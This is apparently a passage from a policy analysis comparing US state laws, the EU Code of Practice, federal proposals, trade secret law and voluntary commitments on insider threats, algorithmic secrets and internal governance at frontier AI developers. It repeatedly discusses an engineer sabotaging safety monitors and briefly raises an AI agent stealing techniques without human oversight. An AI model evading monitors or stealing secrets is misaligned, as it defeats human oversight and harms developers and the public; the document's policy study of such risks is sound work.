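- It keeps a register of every device and location that stores the weights, encrypts them, and checks at least every six months who and what has access.
- It runs background checks on employees and contractors who can reach unreleased weights, or the systems that control access to them.
- It trains staff to recognise and report insider threats, and periodically tests the integrity of its personnel.
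- It confines models in isolated environments and checks training data for signs of tampering.

A signatory of the Code may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, but it has to justify the change in a report to the AI Office, the Commission body that oversees these models. The American framework duty differs in kind, because a company in California that runs no background checks can simply describe the security it does have, while a signatory has to run the checks or show that another measure does the same job.

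Even so, the Code would not clearly cover the engineer who alters the monitors. Its background checks apply to people with access to the weights, and someone who maintains monitoring software may not have that access. But signatories must assess how far their safety measures have been "circumvented, deactivated, or subverted" when they evaluate a model. That assessment might expose the tampering, at least if the developer relied on those monitors in judging the model safe.

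The Code is most specific about internal governance. A company must assign four responsibilities: overseeing how it manages systemic risk, managing the risk day to day, supporting and monitoring that work, and giving the board independent assurance that the risk management is adequate. The people responsible need enough staff, money, information and computing power. A company can meet these requirements by following a model arrangement in which a board committee oversees risk management and executives in charge of research or products are responsible for the risks their work creates. At least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer, monitors them and must not also run research or products. An internal audit function or its equivalent supports whoever provides the assurance.

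If the chief executive left the risk officer's post empty, the company would no longer fit this arrangement and would lose the presumption that it complies with the Code. That would not automatically be a breach, but the company would have to show that somebody else now did the job and had the resources to do it. None of the American state laws would require a company to show this.

The Code has no measure designed to protect algorithmic secrets. Its security commitment concerns "models and their physical infrastructure", and its specific safeguards concern the weights. Ordinary measures such as multi-factor authentication and intrusion detection on all devices would protect a training recipe only incidentally. The commitment also exempts any model less capable than one whose weights are free to download. This exemption makes sense for weights, since a thief could download the better model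 instead, but it makes less sense for techniques, because a small or unfinished model may embody the company's most valuable new method.

Meanwhile, signatories' reports to the AI Office must describe, at a high level, the methods they intend to use to develop a model further over the next six months. The reports must also cover material changes in the risk landscape, and the Code's examples include new architectures that greatly improve efficiency and new ways to train across scattered sites. Signatories must submit the reports unredacted unless national security law requires redactions, although EU confidentiality rules apply. The Code therefore creates another place where a spy could steal an outline of a secret, but doesn't directly require the company to protect the secret itself.

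### Federal proposals

OpenAI wants federal law to follow the state template. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, which OpenAI published on June 2, 2026, calls this approach "reverse federalism". The states would work out a common set of rules, and Congress would then adopt it nationally and override state laws on the same risks. OpenAI has an interest in this proposal, since a single national law would spare it from facing a different regulator in each state. Still, the proposal shows that at least one frontier developer considers these duties tolerable.

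The blueprint is stricter about insider threats than the laws it builds on. It would require companies to *implement* cybersecurity and insider-threat protections for unreleased weights, whereas SB 53 requires them to describe their practices. It doesn't say how strong the protections should be. It also calls for a yearly independent audit of internal controls and governance structures, as in Illinois, and for periodic technical assessments of internal deployments and internal monitoring. The assessors would have a good chance of finding the altered monitors.

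The blueprint is narrower on incidents. It would have companies report those "involving deployed models", whereas the state reporting forms include an explicit question about whether an incident involved internal use. The blueprint mentions trade secrets only as something companies may redact.

Two days later, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that they wanted comments before introducing a bill. The draft has the same basic trigger as the state laws, according to Mondaq's *The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* (2026), and would require large developers to publish frameworks and reports covering security and governance. Reportable incidents would include unauthorised access to weights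 and the failure of risk-mitigation measures. The second category could well cover a sabotaged monitor, regardless of who sabotaged it.

The draft goes further than Illinois on audits. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license the auditors, who would judge both whether a developer followed its framework and whether the framework was adequate, according to the lawmakers' summary quoted in Cybersecurity Dive. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* lists "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" among the draft's defined terms, which suggests that the auditors would have a standard for judging adequacy. The auditors would resemble the chartered private supervisors that Ball prefers, except that large developers would be required to have one.

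Obernolte and Trahan then introduced the frontier provisions as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23. According to *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026), the bill would let an under secretary of commerce set minimum requirements for frameworks by rule. Licensed verifiers would assess governance, monitoring and risk mitigation at the very largest developers. The power to set minimum requirements matters most, because it could turn a duty to describe background checks into a duty to carry out adequate ones.

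Federal action could also remove the state laws that now put the hybrid approach into practice. The June draft would override state laws on the development of AI models for three years, and DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warns that these could include all three frontier laws. But their replacement would also be a hybrid, with much the same trigger and stronger checks.

### Weights protected, techniques left out

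| Instrument | Internal governance | Algorithmic secrets | Insider threats | Description or standard? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Describe the practices that ensure the framework is followed | No duty to protect them; grounds for redaction | Describe how unreleased weights are secured against internal parties | Description, which the company must then follow |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Same, "in detail" | Same as California | Same, "in detail" | Detailed description; the office can add reporting rules |
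| Illinois SB 315 | Same as California, plus a yearly audit of internal controls | Same as California; the company can restrict how auditors handle them | Same as California, with a yearly audit | Description; the auditor checks compliance |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Assign four responsibilities and resource them | Report some new techniques to the AI Office; no specific duty to protect them | Background checks, training and integrity tests, mostly tied to access to weights | Standard, with equivalent measures allowed |
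| OpenAI's blueprint (proposal) | Yearly audit of controls and governance structures | Grounds for redaction | Implement protections for unreleased weights | Duty to protect, at no stated level |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | Disclose governance; licensed auditors | No duty in Mondaq's summary | Disclose security; report unauthorised access to weights | Disclosure; auditors also judge adequacy |
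| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Verifiers assess governance at the largest developers | Restrepo's list of framework subjects names only weights | Framework covers the cybersecurity of weights | Minimum requirements set by rule |

The second column of duties is the weakest. The three state laws bar published documents, official reports and auditors from exposing "trade secrets". These rules protect a developer's techniques from the public and, in part, from the state, but the laws do not require the developer to protect those techniques from spies.

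Theft by an AI agent acting on its own may be an exception. The state laws count intangible property in damage totals and include theft among the crimes that a model might commit without human oversight. If an agent stole a technique worth more than $1 billion, the loss might qualify as catastrophic. Under this reading, a developer would have to manage the risk of such thefts by its own agents. The reading is strained, no court is known to have tested it, and it would not cover theft by a human.

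The evidence supports combining model-based triggers with company duties for two of the three practices, insider threats and internal governance. The Code has the most demanding rules on both, and it uses a model-based trigger. The American laws require less because their drafters chose disclosure, not because of their trigger.

The focus on models does cause some problems for algorithmic secrets, more because of how the rules define risk than because of what triggers them. The state frameworks apply to the developer's own frontier models, and the Code addresses systemic risks "stemming from" a signatory's models. When a foreign laboratory trains a dangerous model with a stolen method, the danger comes from the laboratory's model rather than the developer's. Ball's own bill shows that a company trigger would not solve this problem by itself.

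A legislature could keep its present trigger and still close the gap by making two changes. In California, the first would be to add "and unpublished training techniques" to the seventh item of the state's list. The framework would still cover only catastrophic risks from the developer's own frontier models, so the legislature would also have to make developers responsible for the foreseeable danger of what others could build with their secrets.

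## The case for company commitments and existing law

A developer that loses a valuable training method loses money, so it has a reason to guard the method even without a legal requirement. Anthropic, for example, redacted METR's analysis of its research speed though no law made it do so. People who oppose new rules on secrets, staff and internal checks cite this commercial motive and argue that a developer is better placed than any regulator to protect its methods.

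The developer knows which folders hold its best methods, which engineers can change a monitor and which precautions would slow research for little benefit. A regulator would have to learn all this, and relearn it as the systems changed. The developer can also act faster. Its security team can restrict access to an open folder the afternoon they notice it, whereas New York's RAISE Act takes effect more than a year after the governor first signed it. A detailed security rule on that timetable could be out of date before it took effect.

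On this view, the government should enforce the laws it already has, and companies should make public commitments about the rest.

### Koonin's doubts about verification

Steven Koonin, a former under secretary for science at the US Department of Energy, doubts that governments can control the development of advanced AI at all. In *Regulating AI Development*, Koonin (2026) compares it with nuclear and biological weapons. Inspectors can check nuclear agreements because enrichment plants are large and weapons-grade material passes through supply chains that governments can watch. Biological weapons are harder to detect, but companies that make DNA to order can screen for dangerous sequences. Koonin argues that AI training can't be monitored in either way. From outside, a rented cluster training a language model looks like one forecasting the weather. Anyone can copy weights in seconds, and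 the main methods are published.

Another objection to bank-style supervision is that AI developers have less reason than banks to put up with it. Banks accept supervisors because they need charters, deposit insurance and access to the central bank. An AI developer needs none of these, so if it found supervision intolerable, it could move abroad, spread its work across countries or publish its weights.

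The verification argument is strong against worldwide limits on who may train a powerful model but much weaker against rules on a developer's internal practices, because the government already knows who the leading American developers are and where they work. It can find out whether a risk officer's post is empty without using satellites. Algorithmic secrets are, by definition, not in the open literature. The threat to relocate is more serious, but Koonin offers no example of a developer that has relocated, and the move would disrupt the research the company was trying to protect.

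Koonin's paper argues against trying to control AI development globally, but it does not support leaving American developers unsupervised. He would require frontier developers in the United States to keep detailed records of capabilities, safety evaluations and incidents, and to make them available in confidence to a designated government body. He also sees merit in an examiner who can require fixes before a problem becomes a public crisis, though he warns that documentation rules often turn into ineffective bureaucracy and, at worst, "compliance theater".

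### How trade secret law works

Two federal statutes protect a developer's techniques. The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 made stealing trade secrets a federal crime, and the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 let owners sue in federal court. Both use the definition in govinfo's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, which covers almost any business, scientific or technical information, including methods, techniques and code, in any form. The owner must have taken "reasonable measures" to keep the information secret. It must also have economic value because other people who could profit from it don't generally know it and can't readily find it out by proper means. An unpublished training recipe that saves its owner a large sum on every model should qualify if the owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret.

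Trade secret law comes closest to imposing a security duty in its requirement that owners take "reasonable measures" to keep their information secret. Courts look at what a company actually does, according to IPWatchdog's *When Trade Secret Claims Become Non-Competes by Another Name* (2026). Confidentiality agreements and access controls help the owner's case, while broad sharing, personal devices and casual emailing hurt it. A developer that left its best method in a folder open to several hundred employees might therefore lose trade secret protection for it.

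But the developer's only penalty for carelessness is losing that protection, which benefits the thief. The statute also doesn't tie the measures to the likely attacker, so precautions that a court considers reasonable could still be far too weak to stop a foreign intelligence service.

The owner can sue, and federal prosecutors can bring either of two criminal charges:

| Route | What the owner or prosecutor must show | Main consequences |
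|---|---|---|
| Civil suit by the owner | Someone acquired, used or disclosed the secret through improper means, such as theft, bribery or breach of a duty of secrecy | Court orders; damages for the owner's loss and the thief's gain, or a royalty; up to twice that sum in addition if the act was wilful and malicious |
| Prosecution for theft of trade secrets | Intent to turn the secret to someone else's economic benefit, knowing or intending that this will injure the owner | Up to 10 years in prison; for organisations, a fine of up to $5 million or three times the secret's value, whichever is greater |
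| Prosecution for economic espionage | Intent or knowledge that the offence will benefit a foreign government or its agents | Up to 15 years in prison and a $5 million fine; for organisations, up to $10 million or three times the secret's value, whichever is greater |

The Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* states that an individual convicted of ordinary trade secret theft can also be fined up to $250,000 or twice the loss or gain. The attorney general can ask a civil court to stop a violation, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 18, §1836*. An owner must sue within three years of when they discovered the misappropriation or should have.

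This law covers attempts and conspiracies, so the police can arrest someone before the secret changes hands, and the prospect of 15 years in prison presumably deters some people. Critics who sometimes describe it as acting only after a theft are therefore a little unfair. But all of this depends on somebody noticing in time, and once a foreign laboratory has learned a method, a court order can't take that knowledge back. The criminal provisions, also on govinfo, apply abroad if the offender is American or if any act furthering the offence took place in the United States. Copying a file in San Francisco would normally count. An indictment has little effect, however, on a foreign intelligence officer whose government won't extradite them.

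### Knowledge in an employee's memory

An employee who memorises a secret can still misappropriate it. The Ninth Circuit's *23.16 Trade Secret—Defined (18 U.S.C. § 1839(3))*, a model instruction for juries in California and other western states, explains that memorised facts may be trade secrets but an employee's personal skills, talents and abilities are not. This distinction is hard to apply to AI research. Someone who has spent two years learning which training runs fail and why has learned facts about the employer's experiments and also become better at designing new ones.

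The law deliberately leaves such people free to change jobs. Under the federal act, a court can't stop a person from taking a job, and any conditions it places on the job must rest on evidence of threatened misappropriation, not merely on what the person knows. California courts go further and reject "inevitable disclosure", the theory that a former employee in a similar job will inevitably use the old employer's secrets.

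A recent case between two frontier developers shows how much evidence a trade secret owner needs. On June 15, 2026, federal judge Rita Lin in San Francisco dismissed xAI's trade secret suit against OpenAI. *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced a former xAI engineer to take its secrets. The judge held that asking a candidate about past work was not the same as encouraging them to reveal secrets, and that xAI should have finished investigating before it sued.

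Suing on suspicion can be expensive. In an earlier California case that IPWatchdog discusses, FLIR Systems sued former officers who planned to compete with it but had no product, staff or customers. An appeal court upheld an order for FLIR to pay about $1.6 million for the defendants' legal fees. Trade secret owners with good evidence do better, as in *Mattson Technology v. Applied Materials*. A departing engineer had emailed confidential documents to a personal account and made false statements in exit interviews, and the court upheld an order against both the engineer and the new employer.

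The law is therefore most useful to a developer that already records who copies what. It offers little protection against a researcher who reads a two-page method and remembers it without copying anything.

### Harms outside trade secret law

Trade secret law protects the owner's property. If a foreign government used a stolen method to build a cyberweapon and shut down a hospital, the hospital would have no claim under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, because only the owner can seek damages. The developer might also keep quiet about the theft to avoid embarrassment, and the act would not require it to sue or to warn anyone.

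The two criminal offences only partly cover sabotage. Both apply to a person who "alters" or "destroys" a trade secret without authorisation, so tampering with secret monitoring code might count. But a prosecutor would also have to prove that the person intended to convert the secret to someone's economic benefit, or intended or knew that the act would help a foreign government. An engineer who disabled the monitors out of resentment would commit neither offence, although other laws, such as those on computer crime, might apply. Neither offence covers carelessness, since both require the person to act knowingly.

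Trade secret law does almost nothing to protect employees who report failures of internal governance. It covers an employee who reveals a secret in confidence to an official in order to report a suspected violation of the law. But leaving the post of risk officer empty isn't a violation where no law requires a company to have one.

### The White House accord

Voluntary commitments are supposed to cover what these statutes leave out. The most prominent is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the Trump administration's term for AI. President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on September 29, 2026. According to The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*, each company committed itself to four layers of control:

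1. Internal controls monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and ensure that the models don't hack into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team makes sure that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether they work as intended.
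4. An independent committee of the board oversees the work, receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

Infosecurity Magazine reports that Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves. The accord has no legal force. The National Law Review points out that it contains no penalties, names no agency to supervise compliance, sets no qualifications for auditors and doesn't require anyone to publish the audit results.

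The libertarian Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* regards much of this as a strength. Developers can choose expert auditors without waiting for the government to license them, and can adapt their controls as models change. The commitments might also be partly enforceable, because the FTC could pursue a company that broke a public promise. But Cato also complains that the accord leaves the government's powers undefined. It is unclear what makes a control "robust", whether a good audit protects a company from legal action, or what happens if a new developer declines to sign.

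The accord originally had no dates. The administration and the companies agreed on some on December 3, 2026, and CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists them. By December 31, the companies will form their internal teams, hire auditors and announce a process for introducing technical controls. They have until January 31, 2027 to put minimum internal standards in place, and will "aim" to have the board committee meet by then. The December list names SpaceX, another of Elon Musk's companies, instead of xAI. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing, so a company could meet every December deadline before an auditor had examined any controls.

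None of the four layers mentions theft, trade secrets or employees who might steal or sabotage. The controls are meant to monitor models, so a developer could lose its best training method to a spy without breaking any of these commitments.

The accord would deal better with an engineer who altered the monitors to ignore one kind of action. Both the internal team and the auditor are supposed to check that monitoring works as intended, so they might find the fault even if nobody suspected sabotage. But they would have no instruction to ask how the company had vetted the engineer or who else could make the same change.

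The accord gives companies a structure for internal governance. A chief executive who removed the risk officer might now have to explain the vacancy to a board committee. But no layer requires companies to have a risk officer or explicitly gives anyone the power to stop a launch, and the National Law Review observes that the accord doesn't specify what the committee must do when an auditor reports a serious problem.

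### Anthropic's changing promises on insiders

A developer's own safety framework can include commitments that go beyond the accord. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, is a useful example because its treatment of insiders has changed several times. Other developers' frameworks may be stricter or looser.

In 2025, the policy included an "ASL-3 Security Standard" for models that Anthropic considered dangerous enough to need extra protection. The standard was meant to make it hard for most attackers to steal the weights. It covered criminal hackers, corporate espionage teams and some risk from employees, but not state-sponsored programmes that targeted Anthropic specifically. Because it concerned weights, it did not cover the theft of training methods.

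On May 14, 2025, Anthropic amended a footnote in its policy to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state from its security standard. Until then, the footnote had explicitly excluded only insiders who were both highly sophisticated and compromised by a state. The policy counted insiders as sophisticated if they had continuing access to systems that process the weights, or could request temporary access. The amended standard therefore covered only insiders who had no such access and were not compromised by a state.

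This change has a reasonable defence. Stopping a trusted engineer who works for a foreign intelligence service is extremely difficult, and a company that admits it can't yet do so is more honest than one that promises it can. But customers and the public had no say in the change, and the standard no longer covers the attackers they might most want it to address.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced that approach in February 2026. *Anthropic Unveils RSP Version 3 with Major AI Safety Overhaul* (Kim, 2026) reports that the new version separates what Anthropic can achieve alone from what would need action across the industry. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reads it as requiring security that addresses insider threats, and as advising the industry to defend against insiders up to and including the chief executive. Anthropic could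 fall short of the industry advice without breaking a commitment, because that advice is only a recommendation. Kim also reports that Anthropic plans to keep records of critical development work and have AI systems search them for signs of insider threats. If those records included changes to monitoring software, they could help expose the tampering engineer.

The public version of Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, a list of the company's safety goals, omits sensitive intellectual property and details of current protections that might help an attacker. The complete version is available to all full-time employees, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board. This improves internal accountability, since staff can check whether the company is keeping its promises. However, the redactions don't keep the information from a disloyal employee.

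The case for voluntary commitments rests partly on how quickly companies can improve them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), for example, took effect on July 8, less than five months after version 3.0. But a company can weaken a commitment just as quickly. Thezvi argues that the move to version 3.0 broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. SB 53 makes it harder for a large developer to ignore such a promise, but the developer can still rewrite it as easily as before.

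### Private losses and public losses

The commercial argument is right that developers will protect what is valuable to them, but a company has a financial reason to prevent only the losses it bears itself. Koonin concedes in another context that older controls on dangerous technology worked partly because the harm from misuse fell mainly on those who possessed it, and that this isn't true of AI.

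Suppose a security measure reduces the chance of a theft by *p*. In a theft, the company would lose *L* and everyone else would lose *H*. The company gains from buying the measure if it costs less than *p* × *L*, and society as a whole gains if it costs less than *p* × (*L* + *H*).

In a hypothetical example, a security measure costs a company $30 million and reduces the chance of theft by two percentage points. A theft would cost the company $500 million and the public another $5 billion. The company would decline the measure because its own expected saving is only $10 million, even though the expected saving to the company and the public combined is $110 million.

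The difference between the harm to the developer and the harm to the public is likely to be largest when a foreign government steals a method. Developers will work hard to prevent theft by competitors, who may take their customers. A foreign weapons programme could do the public far more harm with the same method, yet may never take a customer from the developer.

Defenders of the market can reasonably reply that frontier developers' secrets may be worth so much that *L* alone justifies most precautions. If the theft would cost the company $2 billion, the same $30 million measure saves it $40 million on average, so the company will pay for it without any law. Many precautions also work against several kinds of thief, so a developer that locks out its competitors will make espionage harder too. The public's loss then changes the decision only for measures that are too expensive for the company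 but still worthwhile for society. Protection against the most capable state attackers probably belongs in that group, since it is costly and slows research.

Even there, a regulator might not close the gap between private and public losses. It could require the wrong measures or create new places from which secrets could leak. Developers already complain about disclosure rules. When California required summaries of training data, xAI called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", but a federal judge refused to block it in March 2026, according to JD Supra's *Court Upholds California AI Transparency Law, Rejecting X.AI’s Trade Secret Defense* (2026). A duty to protect techniques would avoid the worst of this problem because developers need not publish anything about them, although inspectors would still need to see some of what they were checking.

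The market argument is weakest for internal governance. Guarding a secret protects the company's revenue, but a risk officer who stops a launch delays revenue, and the company loses the most when a competitor is about to release something better. A company may still want the officer, because a disaster could bring lawsuits and drive away customers. But the revenue from launching is immediate and fairly certain, while the disaster may never happen and would mostly harm other people if it did.

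## The case for government security standards and inspection

A foreign intelligence service can put more people, money and time into a theft than a company's security team can put into preventing it. A developer that tries to keep up slows its own research, and competitors that don't try can pull ahead. Supporters of government standards conclude that developers need help from the state and rules that bind all of them. They also want outsiders to check each company's security, because a company can easily overrate its own.

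RAND grades the security of model weights from level 1 to level 5, and has a separate scale for algorithmic secrets. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter essay by attacksurfaceai, puts frontier developers at about level 3 for weights. A company at that level can probably stop criminal gangs and insider threats, but not a state. At level 4 it could probably stop most standard operations by the most capable hacking organisations, and at level 5 most of their top-priority operations.

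That estimate is an outsider's judgement, but some recent lapses did not require a state attacker. According to the essay, unauthorised users gained access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, in April 2026, on the same day the company began a limited release. They used access that Anthropic had given a contractor. Weeks earlier, Anthropic had accidentally exposed the source code of its Claude Code application.

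Improving security can delay a developer's work as well as cost money. In November 2026, Anthropic said it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. A competitor that skipped such work could gain those six weeks. If the law required every American developer to do it, none would fall behind another as a result, although a foreign developer might still catch up. Anthropic's decision weakens this argument a little, because it shows that a company will sometimes accept a delay without being legally required to.

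Competition is a reason for the government to compel developers to improve security, but the strength of state attackers is mainly a reason to help them, and that help could be substantial. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND study (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), describes government "red teams", which break into systems with permission to find weaknesses. These teams can use classified intelligence to imitate particular states. One spent eight months testing a single federal agency, while commercial tests typically last two or three months. But the government cut the number of testers at its civilian cybersecurity agency, CISA, in 2025, so this help may be scarce.

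### Eight American security regimes

Mitch and colleagues compared American regimes that make private organisations protect dangerous sites or sensitive data. They also held 17 interviews with people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity, though few were current employees of AI developers. The study counts seven regimes but lists eight:

| Regime | Who must comply | Who oversees it | A lesson from its record |
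|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards | High-risk chemical sites | Department of Homeland Security | The department left its cybersecurity guidance unrevised for over a decade, and its legal authority lapsed in 2023 |
| Critical infrastructure standards for the electric grid | Large power companies | An industry body and a federal regulator | Some companies did not fully follow the standards while they were voluntary, and Congress made them enforceable in 2005 |
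| Nuclear reactor regulation | Nuclear plant operators | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Nobody can run a plant without a licence, which the commission can suspend or revoke |
| National Industrial Security Program | Contractors with classified information | Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency | A company that loses its clearance can't do classified work |
| Defence acquisition rules on cybersecurity | Contractors with other sensitive defence information | Department of Defense | Contractors vouched for themselves until audits in 2019 found basic protections missing |
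| FedRAMP | Cloud providers used by federal agencies | General Services Administration | Slow approvals led some agencies to use uncertified services |
| HIPAA | Health care organisations | Department of Health and Human Services | Investigative staff fell by 30 percent between 2010 and 2023 while breaches rose sharply |
| Payment card security standard | Merchants, banks and payment processors | An industry council | Some scanning tools missed known flaws, so insecure companies received certificates |

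Lawmakers and industries created these regimes for different reasons. In electricity and card payments, one careless company could endanger all the others. In chemicals and nuclear power, much of the harm from a security failure would fall on people outside the company. The remaining regimes protect patients' records or government information. The theft of a powerful training method most resembles the chemical and nuclear cases, because the developer would bear only part of the harm.

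Mitch and colleagues conclude that a regime needs a capable overseer, clear requirements, independent verification and credible enforcement, and that weakness in any of these tends to reduce compliance. The evidence is clearest for independent verification. When the health department began auditing organisations that had assessed themselves, it found widespread failures to protect electronic records. The Department of Defense found similar problems with self-assessment and now requires outside assessments of many contractors.

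The requirements can be prescriptive, such as a rule on how to encrypt a file, or they can set an outcome and let the company choose how to achieve it. Prescriptive rules are easier to understand and check, but companies may neglect anything the rules don't list. Outcome-based rules adapt better to different companies and new threats, but inspectors need the skill to judge whether a company's method is good enough. Mitch and colleagues favour a mixture for AI, where technical security standards are still immature. They also recommend matching the burden to the risk and consulting companies early.

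Overseers usually give an organisation a list of faults and a deadline to fix them, and keep fines for failures that are serious, repeated or wilful.

The study's main limitation is that little public data exists on how secure the regulated organisations are, so Mitch and colleagues could not establish which regime works best. They have good evidence that inspectors find neglect that companies miss or don't report, but much less that inspection would stop a determined foreign spy.

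### Four models for AI developers

RAND's strictest model would require an act of Congress. A new institute in the Department of Commerce would approve the security plans of high-risk developers, interview their staff and check whether the companies follow the plans. Government red teams would try to break in. Developers would have 72 hours to report a significant security incident, and those that failed an inspection would get a deadline to fix the problems. In RAND's illustration, fines for critical failures start at $10 million, with perhaps another $5 million for each day the problem continues. The institute could also halt training.

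A second model would use the government's buying power. The General Services Administration would authorise developers whose models federal agencies use, after tests by accredited private assessors. The requirements would be stricter for more sensitive data, and the government could withdraw authorisation from a developer that didn't fix its faults. The scheme wouldn't cover developers that don't sell to the government.

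Developers could instead form a consortium that writes standards, accredits auditors and publishes a list of certified models. Developers know more than officials about which measures work and what they cost. But the consortium's main sanctions would be bad publicity and expulsion, and it might keep its standards low so that companies would join. RAND's fourth option is self-regulation with government support, in which agencies help to write standards, share intelligence, test defences and vet staff.

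| Model | Algorithmic secrets | Staff | RAND's rating for both security and compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | The regulator could cover them, but RAND's sample standard on state attackers names only weights | Companies assess their personnel practices; inspectors interview staff; employees can report violations in confidence | High |
| Authorisation for federal use | Mostly outside its purpose, which is to protect the models that agencies use | RAND describes no separate vetting rule | Medium |
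| Industry consortium | Members decide | The consortium accredits companies' compliance officers | Medium-low |
| Self-regulation with government support | Companies decide, with intelligence about likely attackers | Agencies help to vet people in sensitive jobs | Low |

The ratings are RAND's judgements about regulatory models that nobody has tried. Even the strictest would protect training methods only if the regulator chose to include them. RAND says these regulatory models could also secure a developer's designs and training data, but it leaves the detailed controls for later.

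RAND discusses staff vetting in most detail under the weakest regulatory model. The government could give security clearances to AI researchers in sensitive jobs, but clearances require US citizenship and many leading researchers are foreign. It could investigate people without issuing clearances, which might include foreigners but would need new legal authority. A simpler option is to check names against security databases and tell the company only whether each person passed. Under the chemical programme, such checks identified at least ten people with suspected links to terrorism who had sought access to sites. The checks can also flag innocent people, and they may miss an employee who is careless or short of money.

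None of this vetting depends on self-regulation. Congress could require developers to use it and make it part of the strictest model.

### How the government supervises cleared contractors

The National Industrial Security Program is an example of continuing supervision of staff. It requires companies that handle classified information to hold a clearance for their facility, and their employees to hold personal clearances.

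The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency investigates each employee's background before granting a clearance. Afterwards it keeps searching criminal, financial and terrorism databases for signs of new risk. The company must give the agency extensive information about its security procedures. Federal regulation also requires the company to inspect itself every year and to appoint a senior official to run an insider threat programme. If the company breaks the rules, the government can terminate its facility clearance. An individual who deliberately mishandles classified information can go to prison.

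These rules would have dealt with two of the failures in Ball and Ramakrishnan's argument. A company could not give a new engineer access to classified systems before the background investigation. It also could not leave a classified method in a folder open to several hundred employees, since each reader would need both a clearance and a work-related reason to see it. The rules would do little about an empty risk officer's post, because they cover the protection of information and not who can stop a launch.

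The programme would not transfer easily to AI. A developer's own training method isn't government information, so Congress would have to extend the rules to cover it. Contractors accept the burden because they want government work, and Mitch and colleagues note that those less reliant on such work can opt out, so a mandatory scheme for developers would have to work more like a nuclear licence. The agency also has a backlog of investigations, which could leave researchers waiting to start work. The programme is expensive for small companies, though that matters less for frontier developers.

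Vetting can fail even under these rules. Edward Snowden was working for a cleared contractor when he copied National Security Agency files in 2013.

### Federal mandates so far

No federal law yet imposes such a regime on frontier developers in general. Section 1513 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 comes closest. It directs the Department of Defense to develop cyber and physical security standards for the AI it acquires, including protections against insider threats and theft, and to apply them through its contracts. This resembles RAND's buying-power model and has the same gap, since it doesn't cover developers that do no defence work.

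President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 is broader but voluntary. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) explains that developers of the most capable models may give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a model to other trusted partners. The order expressly does not create a licensing requirement. It concerns what models can do, especially in hacking, so the government would not learn from it how a developer vets its engineers.

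Officials have nevertheless intervened forcefully. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) recounts how the Commerce Department imposed export controls that made Anthropic disable its Fable 5 model, and the White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI. Informal negotiations ended both restrictions. Developers can't prepare for such interventions as they could for inspections against published standards, so even companies that dislike regulation have some reason to want a formal system.

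### Examiners on the Federal Reserve model

In August 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) published a detailed federal plan, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*. Under the plan, the government would set and regularly update minimum standards for developers' safety frameworks. Updates could change the technical requirements but not lower the margin of safety. Each company would name an officer responsible for its framework.

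ARI separates the question of whether a company follows its framework from the question of whether the framework is good enough. Accredited private firms might eventually help check compliance, but only the government would judge adequacy. Illinois's auditors, by contrast, deal mainly with compliance.

ARI wants a standing team to examine each developer's practices, as the Federal Reserve does for the largest banks, while other officials test its models. The two complement each other because a test might show that a model had crossed a danger threshold and the company had done nothing, while an examiner might find that the company had never run the test. Incident reports and whistleblowers could prompt extra examinations. In an emergency the government could halt development, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless officials asked a court to extend it.

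The plan has much less on secrets and disloyal staff. Its five areas of risk are weapons such as biological and nuclear ones, hacking, automated AI research, manipulation, and models that act outside human control. They do not include the theft of techniques or sabotage by employees. An examiner checking how the company controls its models might find a disabled monitor, but would have no standard for vetting staff. The plan would do more about a vacant risk officer post, at least if that officer was also the one named as responsible for the framework.

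One objection is that the government lacks the expertise to examine frontier developers. ARI replies that the government can maintain deep expertise but probably not enough examiners to cover every company and risk, so private firms may have to supply the rest. Thomas is more pessimistic. He estimates that a good AI engineer earns roughly $1 million a year and doubts that Congress would let civil servants earn that much.

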